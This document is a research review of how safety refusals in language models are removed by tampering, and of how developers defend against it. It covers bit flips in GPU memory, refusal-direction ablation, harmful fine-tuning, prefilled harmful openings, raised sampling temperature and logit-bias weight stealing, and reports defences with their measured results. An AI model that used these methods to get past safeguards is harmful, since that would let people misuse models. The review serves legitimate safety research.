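GPUThor does not make PrisonBreak's direct attack on weights work when error correction is on. The card still repairs every isolated flip, and a double flip soon shuts down the model along with everything else on the card. Undetected triple flips are rare, and an attacker would need them in exactly the right weights. Taking over the memory through the page tables is a more realistic way to attack a language model on a protected card, though none of these papers demonstrates the whole attack.

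Nvidia published new guidance on August 21, 2026. According to The Next Web, it advises customers to turn on both error correction and the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and restrict untrusted programs. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, told its security contacts that the problem had no CVE number, the usual public identifier for a software vulnerability. Together, error correction and the IOMMU block the takeover that relies on double-bit errors, but not the one that used the silent triple-bit error. Watching the error counts also helps, although Lin and colleagues found that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrections. They recommend stronger error correction and memory that limits hammering directly, both of which require new hardware.

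## Why changing the internals works so often

Subtracting one direction, training on ten examples and flipping 25 bits are very different techniques, but each can stop a model from refusing. This may be because attackers can search more easily inside a model than through its prompts, and can retry in private. It may also be because safety training hides abilities without removing them, or relies on only a small part of the model. These explanations can all be true at once, and Che and colleagues found that the success of different attacks shares a few common factors. But the explanations make different predictions, so experiments can partly separate them.

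### Searching text and searching numbers

A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible 20-token prompts, too many for an attacker to try them all. The attacker also can't change a prompt gradually, because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog".

Gradients help less with text for the same reason. A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, but swapping a token replaces its whole embedding at once. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, therefore uses gradients only to shortlist swaps, then runs the model on the candidates to see which ones help. Another approach is to find a good embedding first and convert it to the nearest real tokens, but the converted prompt often doesn't work. *Optimizing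 Against Safety Representations* (2026) calls this problem the "projection gap". An attacker who changes activations or weights can take steps small enough for the gradient to stay accurate, and can use the result without converting it.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two text attacks then available, which could change up to 30 tokens to make a model produce a few chosen toxic words. The better attack succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no safety training, but at most 8% of the time on Vicuna. The low rate doesn't show that Vicuna was robust, because the attacks also failed on test cases that were guaranteed to have a working prompt. Attacks on models that accept images did succeed, because pixel values can change almost continuously.

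Greedy Coordinate Gradient appeared a month later, and by September *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) was calling the discreteness of text only a temporary roadblock. Searching text still takes more work, though. Che and colleagues counted how often each attack ran the model (a forward pass) and how often it computed gradients (a backward pass):

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
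|---|---|---|
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| Prompt rewriting by another language model | 1,920 | 0 |
| Perturbing embeddings or an inner layer | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 1–16 | 1–16 |

These counts measure compute only roughly, because the passes processed texts of different lengths. The fine-tuning row also looks slightly low, since the paper lists runs of 25 and 50 steps.

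Changing the internals works so often partly because it lets the attacker control more numbers. In Fort's experiments, activation attacks and token attacks were about equally effective per bit of input. Across models from 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the amount of text that one perturbed embedding could control grew in proportion to the number of values in the embedding, as expected under this explanation.

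Easier search explains why tampering takes little effort, but not why such small changes are enough. Directional ablation involves almost no search, since the attacker finds the direction by subtracting one average of activations from another. If easier search were the only reason tampering works, embedding attacks should do about as well as fine-tuning, but they did worse in TamperBench.

### Abilities that training leaves in place

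An attacker would have to reteach an ability that safety training had deleted, but should be able to quickly recover one that training had only suppressed, even using examples that leave out the relevant material.

Che and colleagues took models trained to forget hazardous biology and fine-tuned them for a single step on harmless biology papers. For six of the eight unlearning methods, the score on the hazardous-biology test rose by more than 25 percentage points. One step on harmless papers is very unlikely to have taught the models that much hazardous biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the models.

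Prompts rarely recovered the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. The original model scored 70% on the test. For seven of the eight unlearning methods, the best tampering attack brought the unlearned model back to between 57% and 71%, while the best of five prompt attacks reached only 27–39%. A developer who tested only with prompts could have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The comparison slightly disadvantages prompt attacks, because each had to find one text that worked for every question, and a prompt tailored to one question might have done better.

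The eighth method kept the score to 36%, but it also left the model barely able to hold a conversation, so its resistance may reflect general damage. Better evidence that an ability was not just suppressed would be a model that otherwise worked well but needed about as much data and training to recover the ability as it had needed to learn it.

Safety training also seems to build on a model's existing ability to recognize harmful requests. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) identifies individual neurons that control refusal and looks for them in the base versions of four Qwen3 models. Before any safety training, these neurons already responded to harmful requests and largely separated them from harmless ones. Training changed when the neurons fired, apparently by connecting the existing recognition of harm to refusal, so an attacker only has to break that connection.

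*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that the evidence comes from selected models and settings, and does not show that later training changes only style or leaves all core reasoning unchanged. Calling safety training a filter added to a finished model would therefore overstate the evidence.

### Few directions, fewer weights

Refusal also seems to depend on a small part of the network. In many models, a single direction accounts for much of it. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites one group that traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and another that found that about 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the causal effect on safety.

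If refusal fails when a certain component is removed, then refusal depends on that component, but it isn't necessarily located there. A model could have many components whose removal would make refusal fail.

In the 320-billion-parameter model that Shi and colleagues edited, removing one direction stopped most refusals, but only when the edit changed several groups of weights together. Refusal in that model was concentrated in one direction but spread over thousands of matrices.

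Only some changes break refusal. Shi and colleagues' random direction had almost no effect. *AsFT* (2025) reports a similar pattern in weight space, called a "narrow safety basin". The weights could move a long way along the line between the unaligned and aligned versions of a model without much loss of safety, but only a short way in a harmful direction. Accidental damage is therefore a poor guide to deliberate damage, because an attacker can use averaging or training to find the sensitive directions directly.

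### The first few tokens

Safety training may also be concentrated in a small part of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, called this shallow alignment. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Suppose a base model gives these two factors values of 0.5 and 0.8, so it produces the harmful answer 40% of the time. Safety training could cut the first factor to 0.001 and leave the second unchanged. The model would then produce the answer less than once in a thousand tries and would look safe in ordinary tests. But if anything made the model produce the opening, it would still go on to give the harmful answer 80% of the time.

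To see whether real models were like this, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base versions on the same harmful answers, token by token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q:

D = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly. If one gives "Sorry" a probability of 88% and "Here" 12%, and the other gives the reverse, the divergence is about 1.5. In both the Llama 2 and Gemma models, it was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

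Changing the opening of a reply could make harmful answers much more or less common. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with an apology and the beginning of a refusal. The safety-trained version normally refused, but it gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer. Anyone who runs the model can supply the start of a reply, though doing so is not tampering.

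Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples followed the same pattern. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, and the model's probabilities changed most at the start of the reply. Qi and colleagues then repeated the attack with a penalty that mainly kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values. The penalty reduced the success rate after full training from 88.9% to 4.6%. This is the best evidence that the opening matters to fine-tuning attacks, because the researchers intervened on it directly. The penalty protects only hosted fine-tuning, because an attacker who holds the weights can leave it out.

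Qi and colleagues suggest that safety training stops at the opening of a reply because of the examples available. People don't naturally write replies that begin to help with a crime and then refuse, and a model that already opens with refusals rarely produces the harmful openings that reinforcement learning could penalise. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason that follows from the training formula. Once a reply has begun with "I cannot", even the base model can predict much of what comes next, so the derivative pₖ − yₖ is small and training changes little. Their proof assumes that these later tokens are nearly certain, but the probabilities they measured were closer to one half. At that level the bound is too loose to be informative, though the argument behind it is still reasonable.

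Later tests suggest that the shallowness of refusals is only part of the problem. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal after as many as 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer then worked only 2.8% of the time. Harmful fine-tuning still broke the model, although often with a lower success rate.

When Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage partway through a refusal, Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models went on to produce harmful text more than 75% of the time. Training of the kind Qi and colleagues proposed helped less against these later insertions. With 25 harmful tokens, the attack worked 3.8% of the time when they were inserted at the start of the reply and 18.4% of the time when inserted at a random later point. These attacks may work because language models tend to continue whatever text they are given, wherever it turns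 harmful.

The model can still recognize harm well into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserted it at various points in an answer, and read the activations there. The further into the text the marker was placed, the easier it was to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. So a model can represent an answer as harmful and go on writing it, which again suggests that the weak point is the link between recognition and refusal.

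*ShallowDefend* (2026) tries to use this by training a model to write an assessment and a decision before it answers. The divergence from the unaligned model then spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. That removes the fragile opening phrase, but an attacker who could change the weights would presumably target the decision instead.

### Retrying in private

The developer of an open-weight model has to choose the model's safeguards before release. An attacker can then study them for as long as necessary, and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

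Suppose that only 5% of training settings defeat a safeguard. An attacker who tries 40 settings at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). If each try required a provider's service, and the provider caught 10% of attempts, the attacker would have about a 1.5% chance of completing all 40 unnoticed (0.9⁴⁰). The 5% and 10% rates are invented, but Hossain and colleagues did allow 40 settings for each fine-tuning attack on each model.

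Attackers have an advantage when they can adapt to a defence already in place. In the bit-flip experiments, limiting each weight's range stopped most attacks only until the researchers searched again with those limits in mind. Defences against fine-tuning have the same weakness. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best result confirmed by outside testers is several hundred.

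Retries matter less against ordinary models, which an attacker can break within six training steps. Retries also help only if the attacker has a large enough budget. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps and to data that was 2% harmful. Under those limits, tuning one defence's settings lowered Qwen3-8B's StrongREJECT score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, even though the attacker searched again after seeing the tuned defence. At full strength, the attack scored at least 0.82 against every defence in that experiment.

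### How close to total the success is

Published success rates can make tampering look more effective than it is, partly because some models already score high without it. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90 in TamperBench, among the highest scores, but it had scored 0.64 before the attack.

A StrongREJECT score also measures the average quality of answers rather than the share of attacks that succeed, so a mean of 0.84 could come from excellent answers to 84% of requests or from fairly good answers to all of them. Plain success rates count useless answers as full successes, which happened with the translation attack.

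Scores on different tests of harmfulness are only moderately correlated. In TamperBench, increases in the StrongREJECT score had correlations of 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three other safety benchmarks. Each benchmark has its own requests and grading method, so a small difference between two attacks could easily reverse on another test.

The limit on capability loss matters most. Without it, Qwen3-8B fell to 18% on MMLU-Pro, keeping only about a sixth of its accuracy above chance. The resulting model would agree to almost any request but be little help with most. Raising the permitted loss from a tenth to a fifth of the original score also made the models more harmful, with especially large increases for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Readers therefore need a capability score alongside the success rate to tell whether an attack produced a dangerous model or a broken one.

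Access to the internals does not guarantee a strong attack. TamperBench's embedding attack was comparatively weak on the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, though this may be partly because its search was smaller.

"Near-total success" fairly describes fine-tuning attacks by a determined attacker on open-weight models that rely on trained refusals. For every model in TamperBench, at least one attack succeeded without greatly reducing capability. After malicious fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused only about 10% of harmful requests. Its mean score was 0.85 with refusals included, which implies an average of roughly 0.94 for the requests it answered.

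Changing the internals does not always work. Standard directional ablation barely worked on some of the models that Piras and colleagues tested, and Shi and colleagues' edited model still refused many requests about violence and sexual content. Changing the internals is also less reliable for adding new abilities. For example, OpenAI's extra cybersecurity training for gpt-oss brought only a slight gain.

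## Training models to resist tampering

A company that hosts its own model can screen requests, watch for misuse, suspend accounts and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. People who download a model can run it without these controls, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights.

Some defences act during a customer's fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that these need a provider who controls the fine-tuning, so the developer of an open-weight model can use only defences that act before release. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make tampering sufficiently onerous.

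### Training against simulated attacks

Training a model to refuse more firmly may add little resistance to tampering. In the earlier two-token example, the logit for "Sorry" was 2 higher than the logit for "Here", and one step of harmful fine-tuning raised the probability of "Here" from 12% to 44%. If the developer widens that gap to 10, "Here" starts out about 2,600 times less likely than it was with a gap of 2, but five steps of the same attack raise its probability to 43%.

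The alternative is to train the model on how it behaves after an attack. The best-known method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), comes from Rishub Tamirisa and co-workers and uses two nested loops. The inner loop takes the current weights θ and fine-tunes a copy on harmful examples for several steps:

θ′ = attack(θ)

The outer loop then adjusts the original weights to reduce this loss, averaged over different simulated attacks:

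L(θ) = L_harm(θ′) + λ L_keep(θ)

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) explains the two terms. L_harm is low if the attacked copy still prefers refusals to harmful answers. L_keep is low if the unattacked model still predicts harmless text well and its activations on that text stay close to their original values. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. The developer discards each attacked copy and keeps only the outer loop's changes.

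Every outer step includes a whole simulated attack, so simulating long attacks takes a lot of compute. Kuo and colleagues used 4 to 16 inner steps in their own version, while a real attacker can take thousands.

A related method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. If an attacker takes a small step of size η that lowers the loss on harmful examples, the loss on harmless examples changes by about:

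ΔL_harmless ≈ −η (g_harmful · g_harmless)

The two g's are the gradients of the two losses. SEAM trains the model until they point in roughly opposite directions, which makes the dot product negative and the change positive. As the attacker makes progress, the model then loses general ability. But the approximation holds only near the released weights, and an attacker might be able to limit the damage by mixing harmless examples into the training data.

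Both methods assume that the attacker will fine-tune. Kuo and colleagues trained their own defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and attacked them with directional ablation instead. Against SEAM, this raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 1% to 93%, close to the 97% for the undefended model. TAR resisted the attack better. On BeaverTails, another set of harmful requests, the success rate against TAR rose from 5% to 26%, compared with 85% for the undefended model. On HarmBench, the paper reports both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same attack on TAR.

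These rates overstate the attack's success, because a request counted as broken if any of 96 combinations of layer and strength worked. With only ten combinations, chosen in advance using other requests, the attack still succeeded against SEAM on 70–96% of requests, depending on the test set. Kuo and colleagues' defense, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), adds directional ablation to the training objective. It lowered success rates by 10–20%.

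### Rerouting harmful activations

Circuit breaking trains small LoRA adapters at several layers to keep activations on harmless text unchanged and to move activations on harmful text at right angles to their original values. If a harmful passage used to produce the activation (3, 4), the adapters might turn it into (4, −3). Later layers then no longer receive the signal they need to continue the passage. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations during training to bring out the unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to behave well despite the perturbations.

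O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used both methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in models with 6.9 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the suppression, so an attacker would not need biology texts. The quick recovery suggests that the adapters had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

### Seven defences under the same attacks

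Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the settings from each defence's original paper, and ran the TamperBench attacks on the 21 defended models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average StrongREJECT score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's score. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

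The remaining two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from 38–46% to 7–9%, no better than guessing, and the average score after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. The version of TAR that its own developers released lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it also cut MMLU-Pro accuracy from the undefended model's 45% to about 18%. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

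Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, and two of them did better against the weakened attack described earlier, which was limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Booster, which trains a model so that a simulated harmful step achieves less, cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but Llama-3-8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.39 to 0.22.

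Training models to resist tampering does protect them, but most of that protection is lost against a full-strength attack. Only a provider of hosted fine-tuning can keep an attacker below that strength.

### Protecting refusal from directional ablation

Two defences from autumn 2026 aim only at directional ablation. Both interfere with the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction.

INSEP, from Brugere and colleagues at J.P. Morgan, makes harmful and harmless requests overlap along that direction. It measures their separation as:

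d = (mean on harmful − mean on harmless)² / (variance on harmful + variance on harmless)

The means and variances are those of the activation's component along the difference-in-means direction. If the means are 3 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, d is 4. Moving the means to 2.1 and 1.9 reduces it to 0.04. The model cannot lower d by shrinking all its activations, because that leaves d unchanged. At each step, an automated adversary picks the requests that are still easiest to separate, and training reduces d on those. Other terms in the loss preserve the model's usual refusals and answers, so the model has to learn to refuse in a way that still works when this direction is ablated.

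Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP and six other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average harm score, from 0 to 1, for Qwen2.5-7B. Heretic is a public tool that searches automatically for effective ablation settings.

| Attack | Undefended | ART | INSEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Ablation with the affine correction | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
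| Ablation of several directions | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Heretic | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Supplied opening of a reply | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

INSEP did not lower the model's MMLU score. It also had the best average on all eight models under a measure that combines harm, quality of replies and knowledge. The combined measure is useful, since some other defences had low harm scores only because their models no longer worked properly. For example, a defence called AMRA had a harm score of 0.05 under Heretic, but just over half its replies addressed the question.

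*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) instead gives the attacker a stronger, false signal to find. The method rewrites a few little-used neurons so that they respond to the refusal signal by adding a large vector at right angles to it. If the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests differ by 1 along the refusal direction and by 10 along the decoy, the difference between the means points about 84 degrees away from the refusal direction. An attacker who ablates that difference removes mostly the decoy. The method takes about two minutes on a single processor and doesn't change the other weights.

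Under standard directional ablation, the average attack success rate stayed below 10% in all six model families in the main comparison. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Muhamed and colleagues also used Heretic and an attacker who re-estimates the direction after each ablation, for up to eight rounds:

| Defence | Standard ablation (%) | Heretic (%) | Repeated ablation, worst round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
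| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | not given |
| Circuit breaking | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 |
| Decoy Direction Optimization | 1.8 | 18.0 | 65 |

The bottom row combines two versions of the method. The first two figures come from a version with one decoy neuron per layer, and the third from a version with eight varied groups of decoys. In a separate test, going from one group to four raised the success rate of single-direction ablation from 10% to 27%. A developer would have to choose one version to release, so the row probably overstates what any single model would achieve.

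Neither paper tests fine-tuning, which would be the obvious next step for an attacker whose ablation failed. Brugere and colleagues also do not test an attacker who uses gradients to search for a new direction in the defended model. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot get the original, undefended weights. This assumption could hold for a new model, but the original versions of the models in both studies are already public.

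No outside team seems to have published an attempt to break INSEP or Decoy Direction Optimization, and results from earlier defences are a reason for caution. ReFAT also trains a model to keep refusing under ablation, and it looks strong in the first column of the table above. But when Brugere and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score after ablation was 0.73, compared with 0.80 with no defence. They used ReFAT's default settings, which may not have suited that model, but a defence is harder to rely on if it needs retuning for every model.

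*Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a defence that lets an attacker remove refusal but makes the model then give plausible answers that contain fatal flaws. Across five variants of the attack on Qwen3-14B, 91–96% of answers had such a flaw. The StrongREJECT score would not reflect this protection, because it does not measure whether answers are correct.

### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

All the defences described so far start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues removed the source material before pretraining. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of hazardous-biology vocabulary. The stricter version dropped all of these, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the other version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and let harmless ones through. The filtering took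 less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, and they withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by circuit-breaking methods. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles restored none of the hazardous knowledge, as expected if the models had never learned it.

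A model trained on filtered data can still use information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences they tested withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. This weakness matters less if the attacker could have read the passage without the model's help, and more if the model can combine many such passages into a plan.

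OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It had filtered hazardous biology from the model's training data and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini not to refuse, then compared them. The two models have similar general ability, but o4-mini had the full share of biology data. The biology scores of gpt-oss were no lower than its general ability would predict.

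The two findings are compatible. Halving a dataset still leaves many documents on each subject, and a large model may need only a few. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, removed nearly everything their word list caught, including much harmless biology. The OpenAI comparison is also imprecise, because the two models differed in more than their biology data. Casper and colleagues conclude that the results of filtering depend on how developers do it, and note that developers rarely publish enough detail to compare.

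The effect of filtering also depends on what is removed. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that specialised facts are precise and come from a small set of documents, so a model that never sees those documents cannot easily work the facts out. Complying with a harmful request requires no special facts, only the same skill as following a harmless instruction, and no filter could remove that skill without making the model useless.

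Filtering pretraining data might even weaken refusal, because a model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it. Some neurons in the base Qwen3 models responded to harmful requests before any safety training, which suggests that this recognition comes from pretraining. Filtering is harder for hacking than for biology, because attackers and defenders learn from much the same material.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also use some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text, which they use as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They then measure how many tokens of medical papers the model must be trained on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. With 1 billion parameters, a model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while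 the DETER model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. With 113 million parameters, the DETER model needed only three times as many.

Even 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and O'Brien and colleagues' attack would have used that many in about 64 steps. The figures are not directly comparable, because predicting medical prose depends partly on style, while O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge. But they show how much a claim of tamper resistance depends on what the attacker has to recover.

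### Claimed and confirmed resistance

A review by Casper and colleagues contrasted claims that defences resist thousands of training steps with the several hundred that outside testers had confirmed. One likely reason for the gap is that a defence's developers also choose the attack used to test it. If they fix the attack's settings in advance, they may be counting the steps of an attack that would never have worked, while an outsider keeps changing the settings until something does. The number of steps is also a poor measure of an attack's strength, because a step can contain a few hundred tokens or a few hundred thousand, and its effect depends on how far it moves the weights.

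O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step result warrants the same caution, because the team that built the filter also designed the attacks. They say other attacks would probably recover more knowledge. The result is still more credible than most, since their attack was longer than those in the earlier studies they surveyed, and there is a clear reason why a model should be slow to acquire knowledge it never learned.

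### What a higher cost buys

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a run of ten thousand steps on O'Brien and colleagues' model would cost about $50 in rented computing. The cost rises roughly in proportion to a model's size, so the same run on an ordinary transformer 100 times as large might cost $5,000.

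The data may be the larger expense. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with a ready-made collection of biology documents, part of a set of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to produce. An attacker who wanted truly dangerous material would have to find it and know enough to select it. O'Brien and colleagues consider this a possible bottleneck but do not know how good the data would need to be.

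Filtering training data gives weak protection when the removed data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. These models were worse than unfiltered ones at predicting viral proteins and about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80. Recovery cost more for larger models, though even the largest ones tested were small.

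A cost also deters attackers less if they can share it. Once one person strips a model's safeguards and uploads the result, anyone can download it. If 1,000 people use a copy that cost $5,000 to make, the cost is effectively $5 each. Tamper resistance therefore has to stop the most capable person who is willing to publish, which is much harder than stopping a typical user. Filtering has an advantage here because fewer people have the specialist data and want to publish the result than can run an ablation tool.

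Partial resistance can still keep a customer's benign fine-tuning from accidentally weakening a model. In TamperBench, the released CRL version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.26 after benign fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, although it did no better against malicious attacks. Partial resistance can also help by delaying an attacker who has to collect data first, if others can use that time to prepare.

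Tamper resistance protects nobody if attackers can freely download an equally capable model without it, because they will use that model instead. It is most useful in a model that is clearly more capable than every other open-weight model, and it becomes less useful as unprotected models catch up.

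## Closed models and the partial access outsiders get

Someone who can only exchange text with a model can't run most of the attacks described so far. Software on the provider's server converts each message into tokens and then embeddings, so a customer never directly sets any value inside the model. Steering requires access to the activations, directional ablation and other edits require access to the weights, and flipping bits requires running a program on the same hardware as the model. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on models offered as services into 25 classes. Only one class, harmful fine-tuning through the provider's own service, involves a customer changing the model's weights.

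An outsider who sees only a model's text can still identify the model. Zhou and colleagues cite a tool that told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges. If a company built its product on an open-weight model, an attacker who identifies the model can download a copy and study its internals, but still can't access the company's own copy.

Many providers have also offered customers something beyond text, such as output probabilities, control over sampling or a fine-tuning service.

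### Output probabilities and the final layer

Some programming interfaces return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used them to recover actual weights from commercial models. Their attack relies on the model's last step, which multiplies the final residual-stream vector g by a matrix W to get the logits:

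z = Wg

Suppose the stream holds two numbers, the vocabulary has three tokens, and W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The vector (2, 1) then gives the logits (2, 1, 3), and (1, 3) gives (1, 3, 4). The third logit is always the sum of the first two, so every later set of logits is a combination of these two. Someone who sees only logits can conclude that the stream holds two numbers. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on the open model Pythia-1.4B, the number of independent directions among the logits stopped growing at 2,048, the model's true width.

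The same logits also determine W, up to a change of coordinates. For any invertible square matrix G:

Wg = (WG)(G⁻¹g)

A model with the final matrix WG and correspondingly altered earlier layers would produce identical logits, so the attacker cannot tell the two apart.

No commercial service that the researchers knew of returned raw logits. However, OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for the top five tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. A large enough bias B lifts any token i into the top five, next to a reference token R. The two reported log-probabilities, y, then give the original gap between the logits:

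z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

If a bias B of 10 is added to the logit of token i, and the log-probability of token R is then 4 lower than that of i, the original logit of R was 6 higher than that of i. Repeating this for every token i in the vocabulary, with R fixed, gives all the logits up to a shared constant.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final matrix of two older models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the width, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the full matrices would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct.

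In Llama-3-8B, the corresponding matrix would hold about 525 million numbers, 6% to 7% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past this layer, because the rest of the network is non-linear. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers told them about the attack. Hiding the log-probabilities would not have been enough, because an attacker can still find a token's logit, at roughly ten times the cost, by raising the token's bias until the model outputs it. The paper suggests replacing the bias setting with a list of tokens that the model must not produce. It also describes a way to disguise a model's width, which made GPT-2 Small's width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768. A later proposal, *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026), perturbs the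 logits by amounts that depend on a secret function of the activations. Repeating a query should give the same perturbation, so the attacker could not average it away.

Output probabilities are more useful for prompt attacks, because an attacker can see whether a change of wording has made a compliant reply more likely even while the model still refuses. Zhou and colleagues also cite work that uses next-token probabilities to reconstruct a hidden system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

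### Sampling settings and prefilled answers

A customer who controls the sampling settings can make unlikely replies more common. In the 2023 work on open models mentioned earlier, changing these settings alone raised the attack success rate above 95%.

The softmax formula shows how raising the sampling temperature can help an attacker get past a refusal. Suppose a model has only two possible openings for its reply, and at a temperature of 1 it chooses the refusal 99.9% of the time. In 40 tries, the chance of getting the other opening at least once is about 4%. At a temperature of 2, the other opening has a probability of about 3.1% on each try, which raises the chance over 40 tries to about 71%. The higher temperature also makes the rest of the reply more erratic, so some of these replies would be useless.

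Prefilling gives customers more direct control by letting them write the first words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. It has ordinary uses, such as making a reply start in a particular data format. But because safety training acts most strongly on the first few tokens, supplying the opening of a harmful answer can be enough to get the rest. Zhou and colleagues cite attacks that combined prompt templates, random search and interface features such as prefilling, and succeeded almost every time on many safety-trained models.

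Providers have since removed many of these controls. Most language-model interfaces return only text, according to *JudgeStealer* (2026). *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) reports that interfaces that return probabilities typically limit them to 20 tokens, and that some interfaces let customers set the temperature and the top-k or top-p threshold.

The newest closed models are more restrictive:

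- **GPT-6 Astra.** OpenAI released it in September 2026 without support for log-probabilities or for custom temperature and top-p values, as OpenAI's *Changelog* records.
- **Claude Fable 5.2.** Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. A request with a prefilled answer returns an error.
- **Claude Sonnet 5.5.** Both prefilled answers and sampling settings return errors, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*. The older Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 still accept prefilled answers.

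A customer can still ask in the prompt for a reply that begins a certain way, but the model can refuse. The customer can also send the same request many times, even if the temperature is fixed. These limits make prompt attacks harder but do not rule them out.

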